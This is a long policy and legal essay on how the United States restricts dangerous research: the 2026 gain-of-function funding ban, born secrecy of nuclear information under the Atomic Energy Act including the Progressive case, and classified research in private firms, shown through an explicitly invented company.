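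A further category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts judge to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the outcomes. This threshold excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund this work only after a new federal board has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the definition of the banned kind.

Applicants under the 2026 policy have to submit a risk mitigation plan, which must change the experiment so that the dangerous work doesn't happen. Under the 2012 policy, a plan could make that work acceptable through better containment or careful communication. The government adds in a footnote that the potential benefit of research contributing to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. It isn't obvious how much that helps an applicant whose project meets the definition, since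 the funding table lists such research simply as "prohibited".

Reviewers will also struggle to distinguish consistently between a "substantial risk" and a "non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarises a news report in which even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a September working paper, urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria that both human experts and AI reviewers could apply. The biosafety officers in Reno had complained of similar vagueness in the previous policy.

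### Foreign research and enforcement

The restrictions on foreign research reach well beyond gain-of-function experiments. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Officials had 120 days to draw up the lists. Before funding potentially threatening research in other countries, an agency must assess the threat and decide whether the foreign institution can provide adequate oversight. The policy doesn't prohibit international collaboration in general, and it encourages other governments to stop dangerous gain-of-function research whoever pays for it.

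Enforcement begins with the lead scientist, who must state in writing, before applying for funding, whether her proposal meets either definition. An official at her institution then certifies the application under penalty of law. The institution must also set up a committee of at least five experts to help her assess any potentially dangerous project. The funding agency checks the application again and, if necessary, sends it to the federal board, which aims to make its recommendation within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous.

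If an unexpected result means that an approved project may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report it, she can lose the grant, and she and her institution can become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also requires recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, so a university that knowingly files a false statement could be sued as well as lose a grant.

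The policy depends on guidance that agencies had 120 days to write, according to its implementation section, or 180, according to its introduction. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, keeps projects that NIH had already flagged on hold until the guidance and the federal board exist. The 120 days ran out on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy under "future" changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. This is only one university's list, but it was recent enough to include NIH notices from 13 and 16 November. The suspension of the flagged projects, which began in 2025, had therefore apparently not ended.

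### What is left of the controls on publication

Journals gained almost no new duties. Editors "could consider" reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous work more strictly, and authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal advises them to disclose such work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, says the government does not intend to impede the conduct or publication of basic or applied research.

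For grant-funded research, however, the approved plan for a potentially dangerous project can restrict technology transfers, require the scientists to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript, and include other "information sharing management". Scientists who ignore these terms risk losing their funding. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and a cautious administrator might well apply that duty to a scientific paper. Export controls still apply.

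Officials therefore still have some control over communication, but they negotiate it before the work begins. Research in the banned category needs no such negotiation, because federal scientists will have no results to publish. The regime comes close to failing the test of having separate rules for conduct and dissemination, since the government prevents publication mainly by stopping the experiments.

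Under the definition of harm, a significant negative consequence can include an "information hazard", meaning a danger that arises because people learn something true. Reviewers can therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because they fear what readers would do with its results.

Yet the government exempted purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that OSTP will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. A scientist may thus be able to spend federal money on designing a more transmissible virus but not on building it. This line makes sense if the main worry is an escape, because a design can't infect anyone, but it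 is harder to defend if the main worry is misuse, since somebody else could build the virus from a published design.

### Why the government moved its controls to the experiment

One explanation for the shift to restricting experiments is that review at the manuscript stage comes too late, as it did for the H5N1 papers. Earlier on, reviewers can change the experiment, consider whether a safer one would do, and settle any limits on sharing before the scientist has done years of work.

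This is a good argument for reviewing proposals, but not necessarily for banning anything. The 2013 and 2017 reviews both took place before experiments began, and both allowed dangerous work to continue. Early review also cannot catch everything, because experiments can have surprising results. The government acknowledges this in its 2026 policy, which requires scientists to keep reassessing their work and bans research that "achieves" a dangerous outcome even if nobody sought it.

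Controls on publication cannot prevent accidents, so the risk of an accident gives the government a stronger reason to restrict the experiment itself. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of respiratory virus that could spread widely after an escape, which suggests that officials had accidents in mind. They left out anthrax, although it was on their 2012 list of dangerous agents and an anthrax accident had helped to prompt the pause. A terrorist can use anthrax, but it does not normally spread from person to person. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also mentioned "prevention of accidental or intentional lab leaks" in a *Wall Street Journal* article about the 2026 policy, quoted in The Defender's *Trump Bans Most But Not All ‘Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research’*.

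In a *New York Times* essay, the molecular biologist Alina Chan cites a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* that found roughly 300 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021. The true number is probably higher because reporting is voluntary. Chan adds that SARS and similar viruses have escaped from high-containment laboratories several times (her essay is summarised in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*). These figures show that laboratory infections happen, but not how likely an enhanced virus is to cause a pandemic. They cover many pathogens, few of which could spread around the world, and they don't include the number of experiments that took place without an accident.

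Gillum and colleagues describe how scientists draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Michael Imperiale, the former NSABB member, and two co-authors hold that strict safety measures can make such experiments worthwhile. The ethicist Nicholas Evans replies that some experiments are indefensible because no precaution can fully account for human error and institutional failure. Evans' argument is strong for the few experiments that might create a highly transmissible and lethal virus, since even a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large scientific benefit, but it is much weaker for other gain-of-function research.

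Better laboratory safety is also an alternative to a ban, and NIH is pursuing both. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, proposed extending the agency's biosafety rules, which cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards. The comment period closed on 19 October. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) shows that institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection and every incident in the two highest levels of containment. These reports could eventually provide the accident rates missing from the current debate.

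Fear of accidents doesn't fully explain the policy, though. The policy also cuts funding for harmless experiments in countries of concern, a restriction that has more to do with national security than with leaks. Fear of accidents would also justify rules for every laboratory, since a virus made with private money is just as infectious.

The remaining explanation is that funding conditions raise fewer free-speech problems than censorship. An order forbidding publication would face the strong presumption in American law against prior restraint, whereas declining to fund an experiment doesn't forbid anyone to speak. The government can also place some limits on speech within its own programmes. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court allowed it to bar doctors from counselling patients about abortion within a family-planning programme it funded. But in 2013 the court ruled that the government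 could not require organisations to adopt its view of prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. Limits on how a scientist shares the results of a federal project are probably closer to the 1991 case. Using a grant to control papers from her privately funded work would be harder to defend.

The 2026 policy fits this reasoning, because it binds scientists who take federal money and only makes suggestions to journals. But there is little sign that free speech was the motive, since neither ASPR's summary nor Bhattacharya's official statement mentions it. A simpler explanation for using grants is that the president already controls them. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would take "additional statutory action", and Reason similarly argues that independent oversight would require Congress to act. Free-speech law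 may explain why the government didn't bind journals, but the limits of presidential power better explain why it banned funding for the experiments instead of the experiments themselves.

### Would the ban leave the country less prepared?

Microbiologists object that the policy will stop research needed against the next outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control specialist Shahbaz Salehi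 argued that ending the funding completely undermines the main defence against new infections. Another specialist, Brenna Doran, asked what gap in the existing safeguards the new board was supposed to fill.

The government replies that it has banned only a small part of biology. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) describes the ban as the first explicit prohibition of its kind, meant to prevent the most dangerous work while NIH continues to support the rest. He says in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research brings enormous benefits. The policy also lets scientists develop essential medical products, including bioterrorism countermeasures. For urgent work, agency heads can request a review within 30 days if the potential benefits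 exceed the risks and the project either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

The exemption for medical products answers only part of the objection. A company that already knows which virus it wants a vaccine against can continue its work. But a scientist like Fouchier, who hopes to give early warning of dangerous natural viruses, has no product to develop yet and so may not qualify.

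The disagreement is therefore about whether safer methods could provide the same warning. According to Gillum and colleagues, Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani have argued that scientists could get many of the claimed benefits from less hazardous substitutes. Virologists answer that substitutes often miss important features, such as how infectious a virus is or how an animal responds to it. Neither side will be right about every experiment, so a case-by-case review could compare the methods available for each project, as HHS had to do under its 2013 criteria. The ban rules out that comparison for any project that meets its definition. ASM's case would be more persuasive if it identified particular vaccines or warnings that depended on the banned experiments. The government's case has a similar weakness, because it has not shown that the earlier reviews let through work that should have been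 stopped.

Chan wants someone other than the researchers and their funding agencies to set and enforce the rules. A board that reviews proposals from every agency is a step in that direction. But the funding agencies set up the board and make the final decision after it gives its advice, so it is less independent than its official name, "independent third-party review body", suggests.

### Where federal money stops

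The ban does not stop a laboratory from doing the same experiment with non-federal money. A university that receives federal life-science funds must look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it to its main funding agency every year. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages the university to prevent and stop that research but does not require it to. A company with no federal funds does not have to report anything. Failing to introduce equivalent oversight may hurt its chances of future grants and contracts, but that only matters if it wants them.

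Gillum and colleagues found that earlier policies had raised fears that research would move to less regulated places at home or abroad. Such a move could make an accident more likely, and the government would lose the influence it has over its grantees. The government has promised that a working group will explore rules for private research. Proposals in Congress would reach only some of that research. The Risky Research Review Act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, would create a separate federal board, but the board would review only proposals for federal funding. Congress's auditor, GAO, describes a February 2025 bill that would bar federal research grants to institutions conducting certain gain-of-function research. The bill would discourage universities from running such experiments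 even with private money, because they could lose their federal grants, but it would not affect a laboratory that never applies for those grants.

The 2026 policy also gives the United States no way to stop experiments at foreign laboratories that have their own money. The United States can refuse to fund these experiments and urge the laboratories' governments to ban them. According to Chan, at least 53 laboratories in 22 countries now operate at the highest level of containment, compared with at least 13 in 1999. Many more study dangerous pathogens at lower levels.

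## Information that is secret from the moment it is created

American nuclear law takes the opposite approach to the 2026 virology policy. A private physicist may work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, but the government claims the right to control whom she tells, even if she has never seen a secret document. Physicists tried something similar by agreement before any such law existed.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

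In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. By the following March, physicists elsewhere had shown that each split released two or three more neutrons, which might split other atoms. Many realised that such a chain reaction could power a bomb. Those who had fled Europe for the United States were especially afraid that Germany would build one first.

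Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to withhold their results in February 1939. Under the plan, which Quist describes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, authors would still submit their papers to establish who had made a discovery first, but would ask the journal to delay printing them. The editors of the main journals and most of the American and British physicists in the field agreed. But the plan failed that year because the organisers had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and some Americans saw no need for it.

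Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, and the authors could publish them later under the original date.

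Breit had arranged roughly the selective release that the NSABB later sought, without success, for the H5N1 papers. His task was easier because few people worked on fission, many of them shared his fear of Germany, and no foreign health ministry needed the results.

Meanwhile the research continued. One withheld paper reported that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a good moderator (a material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue). German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the American result, had it been published, might have changed the German programme significantly. This can't be proved, but it is more plausible than most such claims because the paper would have corrected an error the Germans actually made.

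Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, recounts how a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 and noticed that Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other well-known names had disappeared from them. He concluded that American nuclear research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

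### What the law covers

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and imposed strict secrecy on it. After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". It tried to separate what scientists could achieve from the techniques for achieving it. His committee could not make this distinction work, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made its members more cautious. They replaced it with a single category, *Restricted Data*, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept almost unchanged. It takes in "all data" about:

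- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and similar substances;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information leaves the category only when the government removes it. This is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase appears in the Act.

Under the presidential orders that govern ordinary classification, nothing is classified until an authorised official decides that it meets the standard. President Carter's 1978 order also barred officials from classifying private research that did not use classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Restricted Data is classified without an official's decision, whether or not the government has a proprietary interest in it. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian,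 wrote in a study for the House Committee that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme until 1975, applied this rule even to information "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

The Act does not mention such a citizen. The AEC argued that "all data" had no exceptions. In 1947 the Attorney General agreed that Congress had probably meant to include private work, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. Congress never added them. When the AEC asked again in 1965, Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, replied that controlling private ideas was a drastic step and that he would have expected Congress to say so if it had intended that.

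The New York City Bar Association made the same objection in 1967, but overstated its case by claiming that the hearings and reports behind the Act contained nothing about private information. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson had warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private persons had discovered. The senators therefore knew about the gap, although this doesn't prove that they meant to fill it.

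Criminal penalties cover only some disclosures of Restricted Data. As the law stood in 1980, a person who disclosed the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country could go to prison for life. The maximum was ten years if she only had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the data for either purpose. Government employees and contractors also faced a fine for knowingly disclosing the data without authorisation. The Attorney General could ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance. A private author who believed her article was harmless would be hard to convict, and according to Representative Paul McCloskey, officials from the FBI and the Justice Department admitted this to Congress in 1980.

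### How information gets out of the category

Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release information only if publication would not "adversely" affect national security. This standard was hard to meet because almost any fact about nuclear physics might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in return for a benefit. It also let them move data on the military use of weapons into a second category, misleadingly named "Formerly Restricted Data". This data is still classified, but soldiers can read it with an ordinary military clearance.

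The scientists who wrote the first rules had little faith in long-term secrecy. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* describes a committee of seven that met in November 1945 under Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the bomb project. Its members thought there might be good reasons to keep much of the science secret if war was likely within five or ten years, but that secrecy would leave the country disastrously weak after twenty. They favoured releasing information that outsiders already knew or could easily work out. The following August, four senior reviewers told the Army that "facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

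In practice the AEC released whole subjects. In 1948 it released research on instruments, mathematics and much of physics and biology, but not work on fission, weapons, or uranium and heavier elements. Its general manager told Congress in 1956 that once the AEC had released a subject, new discoveries in it were not secret from the moment they were made. This has since become less clear, because a 1998 regulation allows officials to treat new information in a released subject as Restricted Data if it has not already spread widely. Quist notes that earlier interpretations of the Act had ruled out reclassification.

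### What a private researcher was allowed to do

The Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data to anyone without authorisation, but it does not forbid them to create it. Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee in 1980 that possession alone was not a crime either, and that they could not require private researchers to submit their work for review. Inventors did have to disclose any discovery useful in producing nuclear material or energy, either by reporting it to the government within six months or by applying for a patent. If they applied, the department could request a secrecy order, which blocked the patent and kept the invention confidential. In one year it renewed these orders on 76 privately owned applications.

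Researchers were therefore free to work, but that freedom was awkward to use. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained in 1957 that nobody outside the AEC's declassification office knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders didn't dare to publish an original thought. Experimenters also needed uranium or plutonium, and the government controlled both. Officials could go much further when private work worried them, as the AEC's dealings with companies show.

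**Gas centrifuges.** In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can separate the type of uranium used in bombs. The AEC feared that the process would work in small plants that were easy to hide. But companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and refusing the American companies would have left them behind. The AEC therefore offered permits that gave companies access to government data if they followed its security rules, shared their technical results and licensed their inventions to the government. In 1961 it extended these terms to companies that did not want its data.

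By 1964 the AEC's own contractors had moved so far ahead that its staff proposed ending private companies' access to the contractors' results. The companies could continue their own research, but a new regulation, Part 26, would require a permit to share privately generated Restricted Data. This would have explicitly separated the rules for doing research from the rules for sharing it. But lawyers argued about the AEC's authority for five years, and the AEC never issued the regulation. According to Quist, in the mid-to-late 1960s it instead asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did.

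**Laser fusion.** In late 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the AEC about using powerful lasers to heat pellets of fuel until their atoms fused. The aim was a controlled thermonuclear reaction, but the same research could help in designing hydrogen bombs, so the AEC considered the results born secret. Without Part 26, the AEC used a "no-cost contract", under which the government paid nothing and the company accepted controls on what it shared. Two years earlier, the AEC's general counsel had warned that requiring private individuals to sign contracts was a "very unorthodox" way to govern, because the terms could differ between companies.

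Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion, applied in July 1970 to patent a design for fuel pellets, and the government put the application under a secrecy order that October. It lifted the order four years later, but the Patent Office still refused the patent, saying the pellets were useful only in a weapon. An appeals court disagreed in June 1980. The secrecy order and the refusal restricted sharing and ownership. Hewlett's history records no order to stop the research, but it doesn't establish whether KMS had to pause its experiments while it negotiated.

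The most recent of these cases concerns Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX), a way of enriching uranium with lasers. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first use of a 1998 rule that requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make every such decision personally and in writing. The decision restricted sharing of the information, and Quist mentions no limit on the work itself.

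The 1998 rule fits poorly with the idea of born secrecy, because if the law makes information secret from the moment it is created, the Secretary can only recognise that status. But a researcher can now point to a decision by a named official, as she could under ordinary classification, and she is much less likely to break the law without knowing it.

None of these companies fought the government in court. *Scientific American* did not either when the AEC objected in March 1950 to parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. By Quist's count, the government has sued only one private party that refused to comply.

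### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000, wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons mainly kept the public out of the debate. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to look into the subject. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading, interviewing officials and scientists, and visiting weapons plants and museums. He then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

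DeVolpi and his three co-authors, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed a draft of the article before the dispute began. They found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that had not occurred to them. The article gave none of the sizes and proportions a designer would need, and they thought a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars. Most saw no harm in publishing it, but one, George Stanford, worried that it would remove some of the bomb's mystique and so encourage somebody to start a programme.

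Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to publish and then passed the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 9 March 1979 a federal court blocked publication with a temporary order. Judge Robert Warren replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

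An order of this kind, which forbids publication in advance, is called a *prior restraint*. American courts are far more hostile to prior restraints than to criminal laws that punish the publisher afterwards, partly because readers never get to see the material and judge it for themselves. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a prior restraint but accepted that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

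The Court returned to the question in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government lost, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a restraint required disclosure that would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) treats this as the Court's test. But the Court's unsigned opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and the justices explained their votes separately. Justice Byron White, for example, stressed that Congress had not authorised the restraint.

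The government's best argument in 1979 was that the Atomic Energy Act allows courts to forbid violations, and that *The Progressive* was about to commit one. Goodale, an executive at the company that owns the *New York Times*, replied that the Act bans people from communicating Restricted Data but never mentions publishing it. A judge in the Pentagon Papers case had found that Congress deliberately left publishing out of a similar section of the Espionage Act. Legal scholars who searched the history of the Atomic Energy Act found nothing that settled whether its ban covers publishing.

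Judge Warren held that communicating includes publishing, and that the Act was not too vague or broad. According to the House Committee, he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Because a mistake could kill people on an enormous scale, he put the right to life ahead of freedom of the press, and he compared the article to news of troop movements.

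That comparison is the weakest part of his decision. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week, whereas Morland's readers would have needed years and a great deal of money to build a bomb. Warren wrote that the article "could" help a country move faster, but Justice William Brennan had said in 1971 that the possibility of harm was not enough. The scale of the danger from a hydrogen bomb does support Warren's decision, because the Supreme Court had said in 1978 that judges should weigh the size of a danger as well as how soon it might arrive.

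*The Progressive* appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 13 September. By then Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, had written a letter containing much the same information and sent it to several newspapers and three members of Congress. On 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The *Madison Press Connection* published it the next day. The Justice Department dropped both cases on 17 September, before the appeals court had ruled, and Morland's article came out about six months late.

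### Proving the danger confirms the secret

To win the injunction, the government had to persuade Warren that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous. In sworn statements that became public, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that it correctly described the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon, and Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, said that it went far beyond any earlier publication in identifying the design used in American bombs.

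The Energy Department normally forbids its weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles, because official confirmation makes them more credible. Before the lawsuit, four physicists who had read Morland's draft could not tell how close his diagrams were to a real warhead. Afterwards, anyone who obtained the article would also know that the Secretary of Defense had said its main ideas were right. A court had observed in 1975 that readers give less weight to rumours than to statements by officials in a position to know.

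Born secrecy makes this problem worse. If somebody leaks a classified document, the government can point to its stamp without vouching for every claim inside. Morland's article had no stamp, so officials could only argue from its contents. They could have asked the court to keep all the evidence sealed, but the lawsuit itself would still have shown that they were worried. Staying silent would have left foreign readers unsure whether to believe the article, but it would also have let a possibly accurate one into print.

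The department then struggled to contain its own disclosures. In April 1979 the Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the release of classified information in the case. Officials classified the letter. It later appeared in full in a national publication, but they declassified it only the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980. The scientists believed that the department was using classification for political ends. The department denied any policy of intimidation, although one of its lawyers conceded that the threat of the law might be a stronger weapon than the law itself.

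### The case for and against born secrecy

The best argument for born secrecy is that dangerous discoveries don't always happen in government laboratories. According to Quist, the underlying assumption is that new nuclear information could matter so much to national security that it needs immediate control. The graphite measurement was such information, and it came from scientists who were under no official secrecy. Under ordinary classification, a physicist who makes such a discovery with private money can publish it before any official hears of it. The physicists of 1940 chose not to publish theirs, but a government can't count on everyone being so careful.

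Born secrecy may also be worth having if it delays a hostile country's bomb by a few years, even though other physicists will eventually discover the same facts. The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that born secrecy was as vital against the spread of nuclear weapons as it had been after the war.

But nobody knows how long the delay is. A Senate committee admitted in 1946 that America's nuclear secrets were mostly "secrets of nature" that other nations would discover. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that Soviet scientists recognised on their own that a hydrogen bomb might be feasible, and that secrecy about the American decision to build one only prevented Americans from debating it. This is a good objection to hiding policy decisions but a weaker one to hiding design details, because knowing that a weapon might work is far from knowing how to build it.

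Morland's article also raises the question of whether a person can create a secret by combining public facts. The government said that only a minor part of the Restricted Data in his article was available in scattered sources, and that nobody had put it together correctly before. Goodale answered that every invention combines known facts, so this argument would let the government claim any new idea about atomic energy. Both have a point. Combining facts can take skill, as Enemark argued about the H5N1 papers, but a researcher has no way to know when she has broken a rule against it.

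The breadth of the category causes the most avoidable damage. It originally covered nearly everything about nuclear reactors, and in the 1950s engineers complained to Congress that this kept universities and companies away from the problems they wanted to solve. In 1956 an official panel recommended limiting born secrecy to weapons. The AEC objected that this would give the military control over decisions about other nuclear information, and said that the existing rules had not held back civilian work. In hindsight the panel's proposal looks better, because it would have protected bomb designs without restricting most honest researchers, although it would not have helped against Hansen, whose letter was about the bomb itself.

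### What the courts never decided

Because the government dropped the *Progressive* case, no appeals court has decided whether Warren was right. His ruling was preliminary, and he never expressly discussed born secrecy, although he could hardly have blocked the article without accepting it. Courts have therefore not settled whether Congress can constitutionally make a private citizen's own ideas secret, whether the ban on communicating Restricted Data includes publishing it, or how widely known a fact must be before the ban stops applying.

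A criminal trial might have answered some of these questions, but in September 1980 the government agreed not to prosecute anyone involved. The settlement also released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of around $250,000, which may discourage other small magazines from testing the law. McCloskey introduced a bill to exempt lawfully published information and anything derived from it, and to punish private citizens only if they specifically intended harm. The Energy Department opposed any major overhaul.

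On the four tests, the Atomic Energy Act separates doing research from spreading its results more clearly than any precedent so far. A private person may generate Restricted Data but needs authorisation to pass it on, and this applies whoever paid for the work.

The government did not always limit itself to restricting the spread of research. In the *Progressive* case, officials tried to stop the article but never claimed that Morland's research was illegal. The centrifuge companies, however, gave up their experiments when the AEC asked them to. The two cases may differ because a magazine article could only spread knowledge, whereas a successful centrifuge would also have produced material for bombs.

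The Act gives the United States very little power over people abroad. The AEC's draft of Part 26 counted information "of foreign origin" as Restricted Data, but American officials have no practical way to silence foreign scientists working in their own countries. The AEC's director of classification conceded in 1953 that withholding what other countries had already published was pointless. European work on centrifuges later influenced American policy far more than American secrecy law influenced the Europeans.

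Only some of the information appears to have stayed restricted. The main ideas in Morland's article reached print within months, and the government sometimes released weapons data by mistake. In 1979, a student named Dmitri Rotow found a wrongly declassified weapons document at a library in Los Alamos. More detailed designs may have remained secret, though an outsider can't verify that. The graphite result had to stay secret from Germany only until the war ended, and apparently it did.

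## Doing secret work inside a private company

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) no-cost contract with KMS Industries was an improvised version of a routine US government arrangement. Under the National Industrial Security Program, created in 1993, private companies may do classified research if they follow the government's rules for protecting it. A company in the program can spend years on work that it is not allowed to describe to its own shareholders. The rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online text of the regulation.

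### From contract to first secret

Suppose Coldwater Acoustics, an invented company with forty employees, sells software that recognises whales in underwater recordings. The Navy wants a version that recognises submarines, and Coldwater would need to study secret recordings to build it.

Coldwater cannot apply for permission to see them. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The Navy could sponsor Coldwater while it was still preparing its bid, if the bid required secret information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most classified contracts, would then decide whether to grant a *facility clearance*, the government's finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information.

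To qualify, Coldwater must be an American company located in the United States, with a record of lawful business. Its most senior manager and two security officials need personal clearances. One of those officials watches for threats from the company's own staff. Other directors with influence over the work must either get clearances or have the board formally exclude them from anything secret.

Coldwater also has a foreign investor, a Norwegian shipping group that owns 15% of its shares and is entitled to a seat on the board. What DCSA asks for depends mostly on how much power a foreign owner has:

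- If the owner has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that shuts it out of classified information may be enough.
- If it has a right to a seat but doesn't control the company, the two sides can sign a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared American from outside the company on the board.
- If it controls the company, a special security agreement can let it keep a minority of the board. Officials normally have to decide separately whether the company may see Top Secret and certain other information.
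- The controlling owner can instead hand its votes to cleared Americans with no previous ties to the company. It keeps the financial benefits and may keep a veto over decisions such as selling the business.

Coldwater needs the security control agreement. It would also have to tell DCSA if it began talks that might give a foreign buyer control.

Each engineer needs a personal clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a *need to know*, meaning that her task requires the particular information. Coldwater must request as few clearances as it can and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. It must also try to keep non-citizens off classified work. DCSA could make an exception for a Canadian engineer if the contract urgently needed her rare skills and no suitable American was readily available. Even then, she couldn't see Top Secret or nuclear information.

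Even a cleared company needs separate approval to store secrets on its premises. Coldwater must keep the recordings in approved safes, vaults or secure rooms. It may analyse them only on computers that a government official has authorised, and it must monitor what people do on those computers.

After a year, the engineers find a pattern of sound that identifies one type of submarine from far away. The Navy has already decided which facts are secret and listed them in a guide, which the engineers follow when they mark their report. Coldwater can challenge a decision it considers excessive, and can appeal to a panel if it gets no response within 120 days. In the meantime it has to keep the information secret.

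### Whom the company may tell

| Audience | What Coldwater may share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, including the Norwegian group | That it has the contract, the general subject if that isn't secret, and usually the total value | The Navy, which can forbid even this |
| The Canadian engineer | Nothing classified, unless she has limited access and the government has authorised the release to her | DCSA on her access, the Navy on the information |
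| Customers for the whale software | Anything about its own commercial product, but nothing more about the Navy contract than investors can hear | Coldwater on the product, the Navy on the contract |
| Another federal agency | Nothing classified from the contract without specific authorisation | The Navy |
| A scientific journal | No classified results, and unclassified ones from the contract only after review | The Navy |

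The Navy has considerable power over what Coldwater publishes because it reviews unclassified material. The company also needs separate Navy approval to release a declassified result. Even if a newspaper prints the submarine finding, Coldwater's staff must keep treating it as secret until the Navy tells them otherwise.

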